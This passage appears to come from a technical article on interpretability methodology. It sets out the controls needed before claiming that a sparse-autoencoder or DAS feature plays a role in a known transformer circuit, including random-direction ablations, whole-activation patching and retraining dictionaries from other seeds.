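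SAE training also gives some protection, because a diagonal feature would add a second coordinate that the real activations never have, which would increase the reconstruction error. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) makes a similar case for a method that chooses subspaces because they depend little on one another, rather than because patching them has a large effect. SAE training gives less protection if researchers then search thousands of features for the ones with the largest effect.

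A claim that a feature plays a particular role in a known circuit needs several controls, most of which apply equally to both kinds of dictionary:

| Control | What it can rule out | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Vary objects, names and templates independently | A feature that only tracks an incidental word | Both |
| Remove the feature, and separately insert it where it is absent | A correlation with no effect | Both |
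| Patch the whole activation at the same place | An effect the component doesn't normally have | Both |
| Repeat the test with random directions | An effect that almost any change would produce | Both |
| Patch only the route between the expected heads | An effect that bypasses the circuit | Both |
| Train the dictionary again from another random start | A feature that depends on one training run | SAEs, transcoders and DAS, but not mean features |
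| Train towards a fixed target effect | An effect inflated by the objective | DAS and similar methods |

The random directions need to match the tested directions in number and in the size of the change. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) shows why this comparison is useful even when an ablation appears to do nothing. In small models trained on sequences of brackets, removing two, four or eight dimensions that encode distance had little effect on accuracy, while removing the same number of random dimensions reduced it substantially. The small effect of removing the distance dimensions is informative because the random ablations showed that the test could detect damage. The audit of IOI failures had no such comparison. The frozen-decoder control serves a similar purpose for a whole SAE dictionary.

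Removing a feature can have no effect because another component takes over, as the backup name movers do, so researchers should also remove groups of related features. Inserting a feature can have an effect that never occurs on ordinary prompts, as in MLP 8. Patching the whole activation helps detect such effects, but it can also give a small result when two real signals cancel. Researchers who get a small result should therefore trace the signals' paths before concluding that the component is irrelevant.

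None of these controls shows that a dictionary is the best way to describe the computation. Showing this requires comparing the dictionary with the raw activations or neurons, as in the greater-than study. A feature's proposed meaning also needs to be tested on the model without the dictionary, for example by replacing "and" with "alongside" in IOI prompts.
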